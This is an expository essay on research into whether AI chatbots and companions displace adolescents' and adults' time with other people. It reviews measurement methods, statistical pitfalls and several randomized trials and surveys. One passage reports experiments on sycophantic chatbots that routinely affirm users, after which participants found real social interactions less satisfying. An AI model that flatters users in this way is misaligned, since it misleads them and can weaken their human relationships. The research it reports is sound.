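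Adolescents' reports of their screen time can differ from their phone logs, which have errors of their own. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025) tracked the Android phones of 495 American adolescents, aged 14 on average, for three weeks. The adolescents' estimates of their social media time over those weeks averaged 1.63 hours a day, compared with 1.64 in the logs, and individual estimates correlated with the logs at 0.64. When they described a typical day over the past year instead, 22% gave a figure at least half an hour above their logs and 31% at least half an hour below.

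The adolescents' estimates of their gaming time did not correlate reliably with the phone logs. They reported two and a half hours a day, but the logs recorded half an hour. Only about a third of their gaming took place on phones, so their estimates were probably closer to the truth. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes a similar problem in a study of 49 college students, who reported 145 minutes of Facebook a day when the logs recorded 26. The software ran only on their computers, so it missed any Facebook use on their phones.

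Researchers who log chatbot use also miss some of it. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) used an optional keyboard from a parental monitoring service to collect what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into AI apps. When the keyboard recorded nothing, the researchers couldn't tell whether a child had stayed off AI that day or typed on another keyboard. They also left out chatbots inside other apps, such as Snapchat. Eight users were recorded as one year old, presumably because a parent had mistyped a birth date or somebody older was using the same device.

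People are also bad at reporting what they use chatbots for, which matters for functional displacement. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) asked 52 paid volunteers how they used AI for personal questions, then compared their answers with their donated chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most common kind of use. Asking AI to make a decision for them was the most common use overall, but ranked third in their own reports. The software that classified the messages made some mistakes, though nearly all the volunteers accepted its results as accurate. If teenagers are no better at this, a girl who says she uses a chatbot mainly for homework may be asking it what to do about her friends more often than she realises.

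Diaries and experience sampling rely less on memory, but they don't eliminate error. In *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity*, Verbeij, Pouwels and colleagues (2022) asked 159 adolescents six times a day how long they had used Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp in the past hour. Their average answer was 14 minutes, but logs of their use showed an average of 6. *Validated assessment tools for screen media use* reports that in earlier research by the same team, experience sampling correlated with a tracking app at 0.55, slightly less than a single estimate for the previous week, at 0.65.

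Each method has different strengths for studying displacement:

| Method | What researchers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled estimate | Rough totals for weeks or months | Real differences between children, because many of them guess |
| Time-use diary | The order of a whole day, and who was present | Brief phone use, and anything that happens on other days |
| Experience sampling | What a child is doing, and with whom, close to the moment | Moments when the child is too busy with friends to answer |
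| Log | Exact times on one device or app | Use on other devices, and who else was in the room |

A log of companion use can't show how much time a child spends with people. *Parental Smartphone Use and Children's Emotional Well-Being in Everyday Family Life* (2026), for example, used an app to record when parents' phones were on, but had no record of whether the child was there. Researchers studying displacement would need to combine the log with a diary or experience sampling.

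### Doing two things at once

Suppose a boy's phone log shows that he spent 60 minutes with a companion. He was alone on the bus for 30 of those minutes, at dinner with his parents for 20 and alone in bed for 10. A diary that records only his main activity would show an ordinary family dinner, so the companion would seem to have taken no time from his parents. A researcher who counted the whole hour as time lost with other people would overestimate the loss, because the boy would have been alone for 40 of those minutes anyway. The real loss depends on how much less he talked at dinner, which neither the log nor the diary shows.

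*A Comparative Time-Diary Analysis of UK and US Children's Screen Time* (Mullan and Hofferth, 2021) used diaries from 2014 and 2015 in which children aged 8 to 17 could record device use alongside other activities. In both countries, device use overlapped with both leisure and non-leisure activities. The wording of the question also affected how much overlap a diary could capture. For each ten-minute period, British children answered the question "Did you use a smartphone, tablet, or computer?" American children reported what they had used to do each activity. A girl who checked her phone while eating would have had reason to report it in Britain but not in America, because she wasn't using the phone to eat. British children reported more device use, and some of that difference may come from the question.

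### The fixed length of the day

*Your best day* points out that a day has only 24 hours, so when a child spends more time on one activity, she must spend the same amount less on others. The times spent on different activities therefore tend to be negatively correlated, even if no two activities compete in particular.

We can calculate how strong this effect is in a simple case. Suppose a day consists of *k* activities, each varying by the same amount between children, and that every pair of activities has the same correlation, *r*. If *v* is the variance of each activity, the variance of their total is *kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*rv*. But the total is always 24 hours, so its variance is zero:

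*kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*rv* = 0

*r* = −1 ÷ (*k* − 1)

With three activities the correlation is −0.5, and with ten it is −0.11. So if a researcher divides the day into ten activities and finds a correlation of −0.11 between companion use and time with friends, the result doesn't suggest that companions compete with friends more than with homework or television. Real activities vary by different amounts, so −0.11 is only a rough benchmark.

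Children can still lose time with friends. If a girl starts using a companion for 45 minutes a day and takes the time equally from nine other activities, including seeing friends, she loses five minutes with friends. Her displacement ratio is 5 ÷ 45, or 0.11. A negative correlation between companion use and time with friends therefore isn't evidence that companions displace friends more than they displace other activities.

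*Compositional Data Analysis in Time-Use Epidemiology* (Dumuid, Pedišić and colleagues, 2020) describes a method designed for this problem. Researchers analyse the ratios between activities, usually as logarithms, instead of treating each activity as a separate amount. They can then estimate, for example, how loneliness differs when half an hour moves from friends to an AI companion and everything else stays the same. *Twenty-Four-Hour Compositional Data Analysis in Healthcare* similarly notes that 30 minutes of exercise has different implications for someone who sleeps the rest of the day than for someone who spends it sitting. But the method can't show which activity a child would give up for a companion. It also needs activities that don't overlap, and researchers must adjust the data for children who spend no time on one of them, because zero has no logarithm.

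Lee and Leung show that the choice of measure can reverse a result. They interviewed 388 internet users in Hong Kong, aged 15 to 64, in late 2002. When they measured time in minutes, people who used the internet more also watched more television (a correlation of 0.19) and spent slightly longer on the telephone (0.10). When they measured each activity as a share of a person's total media time, both correlations were negative, at −0.47 for television and −0.22 for the telephone.

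An invented example with three people shows how this can happen:

| Person | Internet, minutes | Television, minutes | Other media, minutes | Internet share | Television share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20% | 60% |
| B | 60 | 80 | 60 | 30% | 40% |
| C | 150 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 33% |

C spends more minutes than A on both the internet and television, but television takes up a smaller share of C's media time. Lee and Leung prefer shares because people with more time for media can use more of everything, which may hide displacement when use is measured in minutes. They considered the objection that shares produce displacement simply because they must add up to 100%, and replied that one old medium's share can still rise after somebody goes online. It can, but the combined share of the old media must fall once the internet takes any share. Minutes can therefore understate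 displacement, and shares can overstate it. Neither measure shows how much television C would have watched without the internet.

### Comparing children and comparing days

A between-person comparison asks whether children who use a medium more see less of their friends than other children do. A within-person comparison asks whether the same child sees less of her friends when she uses it more than usual. The answers can be opposite, as with these three invented children:

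| Child | Lighter day: companion, friends (minutes) | Heavier day: companion, friends (minutes) | Average: companion, friends (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10, 120 | 20, 130 | 15, 125 |
| Tom | 35, 70 | 45, 80 | 40, 75 |
| Leah | 60, 20 | 70, 30 | 65, 25 |

Leah is lonely and uses her companion the most. A researcher who compares the children's averages would find that each extra minute with a companion goes with two fewer minutes with friends, and might report a displacement ratio of 2. But each child spends ten more minutes with friends on days when they use the companion for ten more minutes, which suggests a ratio of −1.

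Verbeij and colleagues found a milder difference of this kind. Adolescents who used social media more than others felt no closer to their friends, but individual adolescents felt slightly closer to their friends after using it more than they usually did. This result held whether use was measured by self-reports or logs. But social media apps are largely for talking to friends, so we can't assume the same result for AI companions.

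A within-person comparison removes lasting differences, such as Leah's loneliness, but not things that change from day to day. If the heavier days in the table were Saturdays, all three children might have had more time for both companions and friends. The comparison can also miss slow losses. A boy who turns down invitations because of his companion might not lose a friend until months later, when the friend stops inviting him. And, as with social media, it would miss any time that a whole group loses because everyone in it uses companions.

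### Predicting one year from another

Researchers often study slower effects with cross-lagged models, as Hygen and colleagues did with Norwegian children. These models adjust for how much time children already spent with friends, to test whether companion use came before any drop in that time. But Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) showed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* that these models mix lasting differences between people with changes in the same person.

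For example, suppose that shyness increases companion use and reduces time with friends, and accounts for half the variation in each. The other half is luck, which changes every year, and companion use and time with friends don't affect each other at all. Companion use in any year then correlates at −0.5 with time with friends in any year, and time with friends correlates at 0.5 from one year to the next. From these correlations, a cross-lagged model would estimate the effect of earlier companion use on later time with friends as:

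(−0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) ≈ −0.33

That would look like strong evidence of displacement, even though no displacement occurred. It happens because time with friends in one year is an imperfect measure of shyness, so companion use still gives extra information about how shy a child is. The model would also give −0.33 in the other direction, and a researcher might conclude that companions and loneliness formed a vicious circle like the one Himmelweit and her colleagues described for television.

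A newer version of the model estimates each child's usual level and analyses only departures from it. It normally requires at least three rounds of data. The Michigan dissertation that the Quello Center summarises used cross-lagged models with only two rounds. Its finding that time online and time with people complement each other may therefore partly reflect lasting differences in how sociable the students were.

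The newer model also has a weakness, because it can miss friendships lost before a study began. If a girl started using a companion at nine and had lost most of her friends by eleven, a study that began when she was eleven would treat her few friendships as her usual level. The model would then remove the loss the researchers were looking for.

### Choosing among many possible analyses

Researchers also make many smaller choices. Suppose a team has three measures of companion use, four measures of time with friends, five possible sets of adjustments and two ways to handle extreme answers. That gives 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 120 analyses, all of which might be reasonable. The choice among them can change the result. In Brushe's recordings of three-year-olds, adjusting for family circumstances reversed the association between screen time and the sounds a child made.

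In a specification curve analysis, researchers run all the reasonable analyses, or a large sample of them, and plot the estimates in order of size. Readers can then see how much the result depends on the choice of analysis. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) did this in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, with survey data on 355,358 adolescents. They studied well-being, not time with people, and found that technology use was associated with slightly lower well-being. The association was only a little more negative than the one for eating potatoes, and technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

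Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that several of these analytic decisions had made the association look too small. For example, combining television with social media can dilute a stronger association with social media alone. In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and others published their own specification curve, with separate analyses for girls and for different types of screen use. They found a considerably stronger association between social media and poor mental health among girls.

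They also objected to adjusting for things that media use might change. Suppose an AI companion leads a girl to talk less to her mother, and the girl becomes lonelier as a result. If researchers compare only girls who talk to their mothers equally often, they remove part of the effect they want to measure.

The two sides also disagreed about whether 0.4% is small. Suppose 40 of 1,000 teenagers are heavy users, and 8 of those 40 (20%) are unhappy, compared with 96 of the other 960 (10%). Heavy users are then twice as likely to be unhappy, but heavy use explains only about 0.4% of the variation in unhappiness because most unhappy teenagers aren't heavy users. Explained variation is therefore a poor guide to how much a medium might harm the few who use it most.

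Running thousands of analyses on the same correlational data can't show whether heavy use caused the unhappiness, and all of them will share any errors in how teenagers reported their use. Orben and Przybylski were right that readers shouldn't trust one hand-picked analysis. But the reply's point about combining media matters more for AI companions, because a curve that combined homework chatbots with companions could show almost no link even if companions displaced a lot of time with friends.

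### When a null finding is informative

A null finding is most useful with a confidence interval, which shows the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For the trial by Hall and colleagues, we estimate that the 95% confidence interval for the effect of going without social media ran from 20 minutes less a day with close friends and family to 10 minutes more. The trial therefore didn't rule out a modest gain in that time.

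In another example, Parry and colleagues' review found that people's estimates of their media use were on average 21% higher than the logs, but the interval ran from 6% too low to 54% too high. The review therefore didn't establish that people usually overestimate. It also didn't show that their estimates were accurate, since nearly every study had found an average error of more than 5% in one direction or the other.

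To show that an effect is negligible, researchers must first decide on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose they choose a loss of 10 minutes a day with people. They can then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out both a loss and a gain of that size. The usual version requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −10 and 10. (It uses 90% because it combines two tests, each with a 5% risk of error.) Four invented studies show the possible results:

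| Study | Estimated loss, minutes a day | 90% confidence interval | What we can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 to 7 | Any loss is probably under 10 minutes |
| B | 2 | −20 to 24 | Very little |
| C | 6 | 3 to 9 | There is a loss, but probably under 10 minutes |
| D | 15 | 5 to 25 | There is a loss, which may be over 10 minutes |

Counting statistically significant results makes these studies seem to disagree more than they do. Only C and D found significant displacement, but B doesn't conflict with D, because B's interval includes a loss of 15 minutes. A and C also agree that any loss is probably small.

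The threshold must also suit how much people use the medium. From Robb and Mann's survey, we estimated that American teenagers might spend an average of about 12 minutes a day with companions, if sessions last half an hour. Direct substitution would reduce their time with people by 10 minutes a day only if the displacement ratio were at least 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. A study of all teenagers could therefore pass an equivalence test at 10 minutes even if half of all companion time replaced time with friends and family. Researchers would do better to set the threshold as a displacement ratio, or to study only regular users.

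Even a study that precisely estimates no effect on the average child can miss large losses among a few heavy users. If 5 children in 100 each lose an hour a day with people and the other 95 lose nothing, the average loss is only 3 minutes a day.

The five hardly widen the spread in the results, so researchers are unlikely to notice them that way. If children's time with people already has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, losses like these would increase it to only about 61. To find the affected children, researchers need to measure each child many times, or decide in advance to look at those most likely to lose time, such as the heaviest users.

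Even measuring each child many times may not settle how many are affected. Verbeij and colleagues had about 79 reports from each adolescent and estimated the association between social media use and self-esteem separately for each one. The association was negative for 33% of adolescents when use was measured by their own reports, but for only about 2% when it was measured by logs.

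## What happens when people are randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot?

In the largest trial so far, researchers asked French adults to have a personal conversation with a chatbot every day for four weeks. These adults became lonelier than the control group and ate dinner alone more often. Smaller trials have found brief relief from loneliness, slight benefits or no reliable effect, but most of them didn't count how often people saw each other. All the participants were adults, and the youngest were mostly university students.

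A randomized trial can only compare talking to a chatbot with whatever the other group did. Across these trials, that ranged from playing word games to talking to a less friendly chatbot.

### Relief from loneliness

Talking to an AI companion can make adults feel less lonely straight away. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. In another, participants used a companion for a week and felt less lonely after each session. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the relief, according to the same paper. But the benefit didn't build up from one session to the next, as De Freitas notes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.

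This relief could lead to more contact with people or less. A woman who feels better after ten minutes with a companion may feel like calling her sister, or she may no longer feel the need.

In a two-week experiment, texting another student reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) and their colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day: text a first-year student they didn't know, text a chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but Sam reduced loneliness no more than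 the journal did.

PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that both texting groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day, so the peers probably didn't do better just because they texted more. But the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out. Either could explain part of the difference.

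The trial gives some idea of what a new student would lose if a chatbot replaced a classmate. It can't show whether chatbots actually replace classmates, because the researchers chose whom each student texted. When the study ended and students were free to choose, those with a human partner were the most likely to continue.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, report better results from an app that encourages users to see other people. They randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions either to use the app, Flourish, at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. The app's chatbot suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. Loneliness fell in both groups during the term, but slightly faster among students with the app, whose sense of belonging also grew.

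Both effects were tiny, with standardised coefficients of −0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging, and they may be due to chance. The smallest p-value among the eleven main outcomes is 0.013, and we calculate that none would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple testing. The students knew whether they had the app, and those on the waiting list were given no alternative activity. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. If the benefits are real, they support the stimulation hypothesis for an app that encourages users to connect with other people, but not for one designed to keep them talking to the chatbot.

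### What a small trial can miss

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, an ordinary companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 people who finished the study did their assigned activity on more than six days a week. The two groups didn't differ reliably in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with questions such as whether people felt they belonged in their community.

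Word games are a good comparison for testing whether the conversation itself has an effect, because both activities involve typing alone, but they are a poor one for measuring lost time. If a man would otherwise have spent those ten minutes a day with his wife, he loses them whether he chats with Replika or plays Wordle, so there would be no difference between the groups even though both activities displaced time with her.

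The trial was also too small to rule out moderate effects. Of those who finished, 78 had used Replika and 77 had played games, so the standard error of the difference between the groups, in standard deviations, was about:

√(1/78 + 1/77) ≈ 0.16

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, researchers need the true effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error:

2.8 × 0.16 ≈ 0.45

Suppose Guingrich and Graziano had compared Replika with no activity and had measured time with friends and family. If that time had a standard deviation of 60 minutes a day, they could have reliably detected only a loss of 27 minutes a day or more, although participants had to use the chatbot for only ten minutes a day. Adjusting for each person's time with others before the trial would have lowered that threshold, but only to about 19 minutes if the earlier and later measurements correlated at 0.7.

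The UBC trial had a similar limit. With about 99 students in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the researchers may have missed a modest advantage of Sam over the journal.

Guingrich and Graziano did find one difference between their groups. After one week and after two, Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to (about 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.5 for the word-game players). Chatting may have made them keener to see people, or it may have left them unsatisfied. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone acted on the wish.

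Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike, for instance by agreeing that it was conscious of itself, also said it had affected their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends more, and mostly for the better. The correlation between seeing Replika as humanlike and reporting a social impact was 0.52. People who wanted more connection at the start were more likely to see it as humanlike, but lonelier people were not. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that wanting connection leads people to see a chatbot as humanlike, which increases its effect on their relationships.

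This evidence is much weaker than the comparison between the groups. Participants weren't randomly assigned to see Replika as humanlike, and they rated its impact themselves. Seeing it as more humanlike was not reliably associated with scores on the separate social health scale. Word-game players who attributed more of a mind to their game also reported a larger effect on their social lives (correlation 0.33). Wordle probably didn't change their friendships, so some people may give higher ratings to everything.

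### Comparing one chatbot with another

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, ran a larger trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, but it had no group without a chatbot. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned them to nine conditions, which combined text or one of two voices with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants used it an average of just over five minutes a day. By the end they were socialising slightly less, and heavier users were socialising less than lighter users. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the estimates were −0.02 for the overall change and −0.05 for heavier use.

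Neither result shows displacement. The overall fall could have happened without ChatGPT, because people's social lives change from month to month, and so does the way they answer a survey they have seen before. In the Flourish trial, loneliness fell even among students on the waiting list, so a researcher who had studied only the students with the app would have credited it with the whole improvement.

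The result for heavier users has a different problem. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. Suppose a woman's flatmate moves out in the second week. She sees less of other people and, with her evenings free, talks to ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day instead of five. In the results she would look like a heavy user who was socialising less, although the chatbot didn't cause the change.

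Adjusting for time spent on the chatbot can also undo the benefit of random assignment. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), another report on the trial, found that voice users were less lonely than text users after adjusting for how long they used it. But the type of chatbot may affect how long people talk. If a pleasant voice gets even sociable people to chat for ten minutes, while only lonely people type for that long, then comparing ten-minute users means comparing a group that includes sociable people with a group of lonely ones.

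The same report found that participants were less lonely at the end than at the start, but were also socialising less. We can't attribute either change to ChatGPT, but they show that loneliness can fall even as people socialise less. If a trial measures only loneliness, researchers could therefore miss displacement, or even mistake it for an improvement in people's social lives.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's warmth changes how it affects people. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that expressed emotions and behaved as if it wanted a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

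The warmer versions had no reliable effect on social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness. The estimated difference from the colder versions was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. This estimate is far more precise than Guingrich and Graziano's, and it makes a large effect of warmth over four weeks unlikely. But people in every group spent time with a chatbot, so any time they all lost with friends would cancel out in the comparison, as with the word games. The connectedness questions also cover how many friends and relatives people hear from or can rely on, not how much time they spend together, so someone who left family dinner 20 minutes early every night could give the same answers as before.

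People given warmer versions did become more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future, each by about six points on a 100-point scale. They also found the chatbot more engaging at first, but that difference shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month. If people keep wanting a companion after they start to enjoy it less, they might use it for longer than we would expect from a four-week trial.

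### More dinners alone

The best evidence that talking to a chatbot can reduce contact with people comes from *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026). The researchers asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The study included 12,365 people, half of them in each group, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

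This is an encouragement design, in which researchers randomly choose whom to encourage to do something but let participants decide whether to do it. Some people in the first group presumably ignored the request, and some in the control group talked to chatbots anyway, so the difference between the groups probably understates the effect on someone who does as asked.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the study's analysis plan, set out two opposing predictions. If AI helped people cope, they might eat fewer meals alone and meet friends more often. If it was a convenient substitute for people, they would do the opposite. The results fit the second prediction. The group that talked to AI ate more dinners alone, grew lonelier and became less satisfied with life. Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time in person with friends and family. According to the plan, the researchers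 recorded how often people met friends and relatives, not for how long, so we can't calculate a displacement ratio.

An effect found reliably in such a large trial could still be small. The researchers planned for about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. If the number of dinners people eat alone each week had a standard deviation of 2.5 (an invented figure), an effect of that size would mean one extra dinner alone about every seven weeks.

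It is also unclear which part of the instruction had the effect. Participants talked to a chatbot about their feelings and concerns every day for a month, while the control group had no equivalent task. Writing about the same worries in a diary might also have made participants lonelier. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving someone slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. That would still be displacement, but it would result from the person's mood rather than the time spent typing.

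Two other trials suggest that personal conversations contribute to the problem. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health after a month (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. In the ChatGPT trial, personal conversations were associated with more loneliness than open-ended ones, although that comparison adjusted for time spent on the chatbot. Children who use companions mainly for entertainment, the most common reason in Robb and Mann's survey, might react differently.

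How often chatbots agree with people may matter too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments on chatbots that frequently affirm what users think. In one, American adults used such a chatbot for three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as likely to go to it for personal advice as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions.

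This is some of the first experimental evidence for functional displacement, and for the idea that companions make ordinary relationships feel less worthwhile. It doesn't show that the participants saw less of anyone, since a man can be irritated by his brother's advice because they disagree and still have lunch with him every Sunday.

### Giving up AI

If using AI reduces contact with people, giving it up should increase contact, at least where the loss is reversible. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, one group of adults gave up AI assistants for two weeks, and a control group gave them up for one day. The number of people they met in person increased by about 0.18 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. The two-week group was also less lonely, and still was two weeks after the trial ended.

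The evidence on time is less clear. The gap in daily time spent socialising between those who gave up AI and those who didn't widened over the two weeks, but the average gain over the whole period was not statistically reliable. In written answers, 42% of those who gave up AI described little or no change in their social lives. About 8% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

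When people stopped using AI, loneliness did not fall more among those who had used it for more minutes a day. If AI made people lonely by taking up time they would have spent with others, heavy users should have gained the most from stopping. The result fits better with AI replacing people in small roles, such as answering a question about a recipe, which can prevent a conversation however long the AI takes to answer. But participants estimated their own minutes, and errors in those estimates could hide a real association.

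People in the control group were also more likely to drop out. About 26% of them didn't complete the final survey of the main trial, compared with 14% of those who abstained for two weeks, perhaps because they could earn less than $6 for complying, while the two-week abstainers could earn $80. If sociable people in the control group were more likely to leave, abstaining would look more beneficial than it was. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for the dropouts and got similar results, but reweighting can only correct for differences they had measured.

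### Short conversations and short trials

Only the French trial and Zhao and colleagues' trial both changed how much people used AI and counted their contact with others:

| Trial | Adults | AI use | Comparison | Measure of contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296 | Daily texting for two weeks | Texting a peer, or a journal | None reported |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | At least 10 minutes a day for three weeks | Word games | None; social health only |
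| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | At least twice a week for six weeks | Waiting list | None; loneliness and belonging only |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | About 5 minutes a day for four weeks | Other types of ChatGPT conversation | A scale of socialising |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | A colder chatbot, or political topics | A scale of social connectedness |
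| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | One personal conversation a day for four weeks | Life as usual | Meals alone and meetings |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | None for two weeks | None for one day | People met and time socialising |

In trials where researchers recorded the length of conversations, participants typically talked to the chatbot for only five to ten minutes a day. At a displacement ratio of 0.25, as in the invented case of the twelve-year-old, ten minutes with a chatbot would displace two and a half minutes with people. That effect would almost certainly be too small to detect in a trial with a few hundred participants. But at the same ratio, a teenager who talks to a companion for 90 minutes a day would lose 22.5 minutes with people. We can therefore learn very little from these trials about the heaviest users, even if adults and teenagers respond in the same way.

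Heavy users also differ from these participants because they chose to use a companion. Only a third of the adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. The rest were talking to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to, and may have stopped as soon as the ten minutes were up, whereas a girl who looks forward all day to talking to her companion might keep talking through dinner.

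## Do regular users of AI companions see less of other people?

Adults who are more involved with AI companions report spending slightly less time with other people in person, but nobody has shown that the companions are the cause. There is better evidence that people who already feel cut off turn to companions. Most of this evidence comes from surveys of regular users, which are more realistic than the trials but make it much harder to separate cause from effect. Nearly all the participants were adults.

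### Less time in person among heavier users

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim of displacement. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and 439 of them again about a year later. The average age at the first survey was 30, and a typical participant used the app for roughly half an hour a day.

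The researchers asked seven questions to measure how intensively people used chatbots, only one of which was about time. Others covered, for example, whether chatbots were part of the person's daily routine and whether the person was proud to tell others about them, so the measure combines time and attachment. The second survey also included one question about how long people had spent with others in person each day in the past week, counting friends, family, classmates and coworkers. The six answer options ranged from less than 10 minutes to more than 3 hours.

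At the second survey, people one standard deviation above average in intensity were 0.17 standard deviations below average in time with others (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.27). People who spent more time with others also had slightly higher well-being (coefficient 0.14). Zhang and colleagues take these results as support for the idea that companion use lowers well-being by reducing time with people. When they left out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, the coefficient linking intensity to time with others barely changed, at −0.16.

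Suppose the answers about time with others had a standard deviation of 1.5 steps (an invented figure). Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use would report about a quarter of a step less time with others, or roughly 15 minutes less a day in the middle of the scale, where each step is an hour. We can't calculate a displacement ratio, because the researchers didn't measure intensity in minutes. Some of the 15 minutes could be time with coworkers. A woman who works from home would report less time with people than one who works in an office, even if both see their friends every weekend.

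Time with others accounts for less than a third of the association between companion use and lower well-being, although the abstract states that such links were "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". The part explained by time with others is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02, which leaves −0.06 unexplained. That remainder was not statistically significant, but it is only slightly smaller than the original −0.08, which was significant.

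Three of the six well-being questions were about loneliness, belonging and support from others. So the link between time with people and well-being is partly that those who spend more time with others feel less lonely and more supported.

### The same numbers in reverse

Zhang and colleagues asked about time with others only in the second survey, so their data can't show which came first, heavier companion use or less time with others. For example, a man who lost his job between the two surveys might stop seeing his coworkers, feel worse, and fill his afternoons with Character.AI. In the second survey he would report heavy use, little time with others and low well-being, as displacement predicts, even though he saw less of people because he lost his job.

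Adjusting for his well-being in the first survey wouldn't solve this, because he was fine then. The researchers also made that adjustment directly only when predicting later well-being. When they predicted time with others, they used earlier well-being only indirectly, to correct for participants dropping out.

At least three explanations fit the same pattern:

- **Displacement:** more companion use → less time with people → lower well-being
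- **The reverse:** lower well-being → less time with people → more companion use
- **An outside event:** losing a job → less time with people → both lower well-being and more companion use

To see why the data can't distinguish them, we can treat −0.17 and 0.14 as simple correlations. With two standardised variables, the slope is the same in both directions. Predicting time with people from companion use gives −0.17, and so does predicting companion use from time with people. In all three explanations, time with people is the only connection between use and well-being, so each predicts the same correlation between those two:

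−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The researchers' full model has more variables but no earlier measure of time with people, so they can't tell whether that time had fallen. They acknowledge that two surveys can't fully capture influences that run both ways.

Following users over a year adds little support for displacement. Intensity of companion use in the first survey had no reliable direct association with well-being a year later (−0.03, confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). This doesn't count strongly against displacement, because the test held later use constant and so would miss any harm that came from early users continuing to use companions. Zhang and colleagues did find a small indirect link of that kind, but it depends on the association between use and well-being in the second survey, where it is unknown which came first.

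They also replaced later use with simulated mixtures of earlier and later use. The association with later well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave earlier use more weight. They treat this as a sign that the result is robust. But we would expect the same weakening if people used companions more when they were already feeling low, or if recent use did the most harm.

Another problem is that 63% of the original participants didn't complete the second survey. About 704 of these 743 people had left Prolific, the website the researchers used to recruit them. People one standard deviation higher in intensity had 37% lower odds of returning, and those one standard deviation higher in well-being had 27% lower odds. Contented heavy users were therefore especially likely to be missing, which could make heavy use look more harmful than it was. The researchers corrected for dropout statistically,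 but this can't remove bias from things they didn't measure. For example, some people may have left Prolific because they had found a job that kept them busy and among other people.

### Loneliness as cause and effect

Researchers can learn more about whether companion use or loneliness comes first by measuring both several times. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year, of whom 979 completed all four surveys. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the participants' average age was 40 and that between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one survey. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people were probably less involved than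 the Character.AI users.

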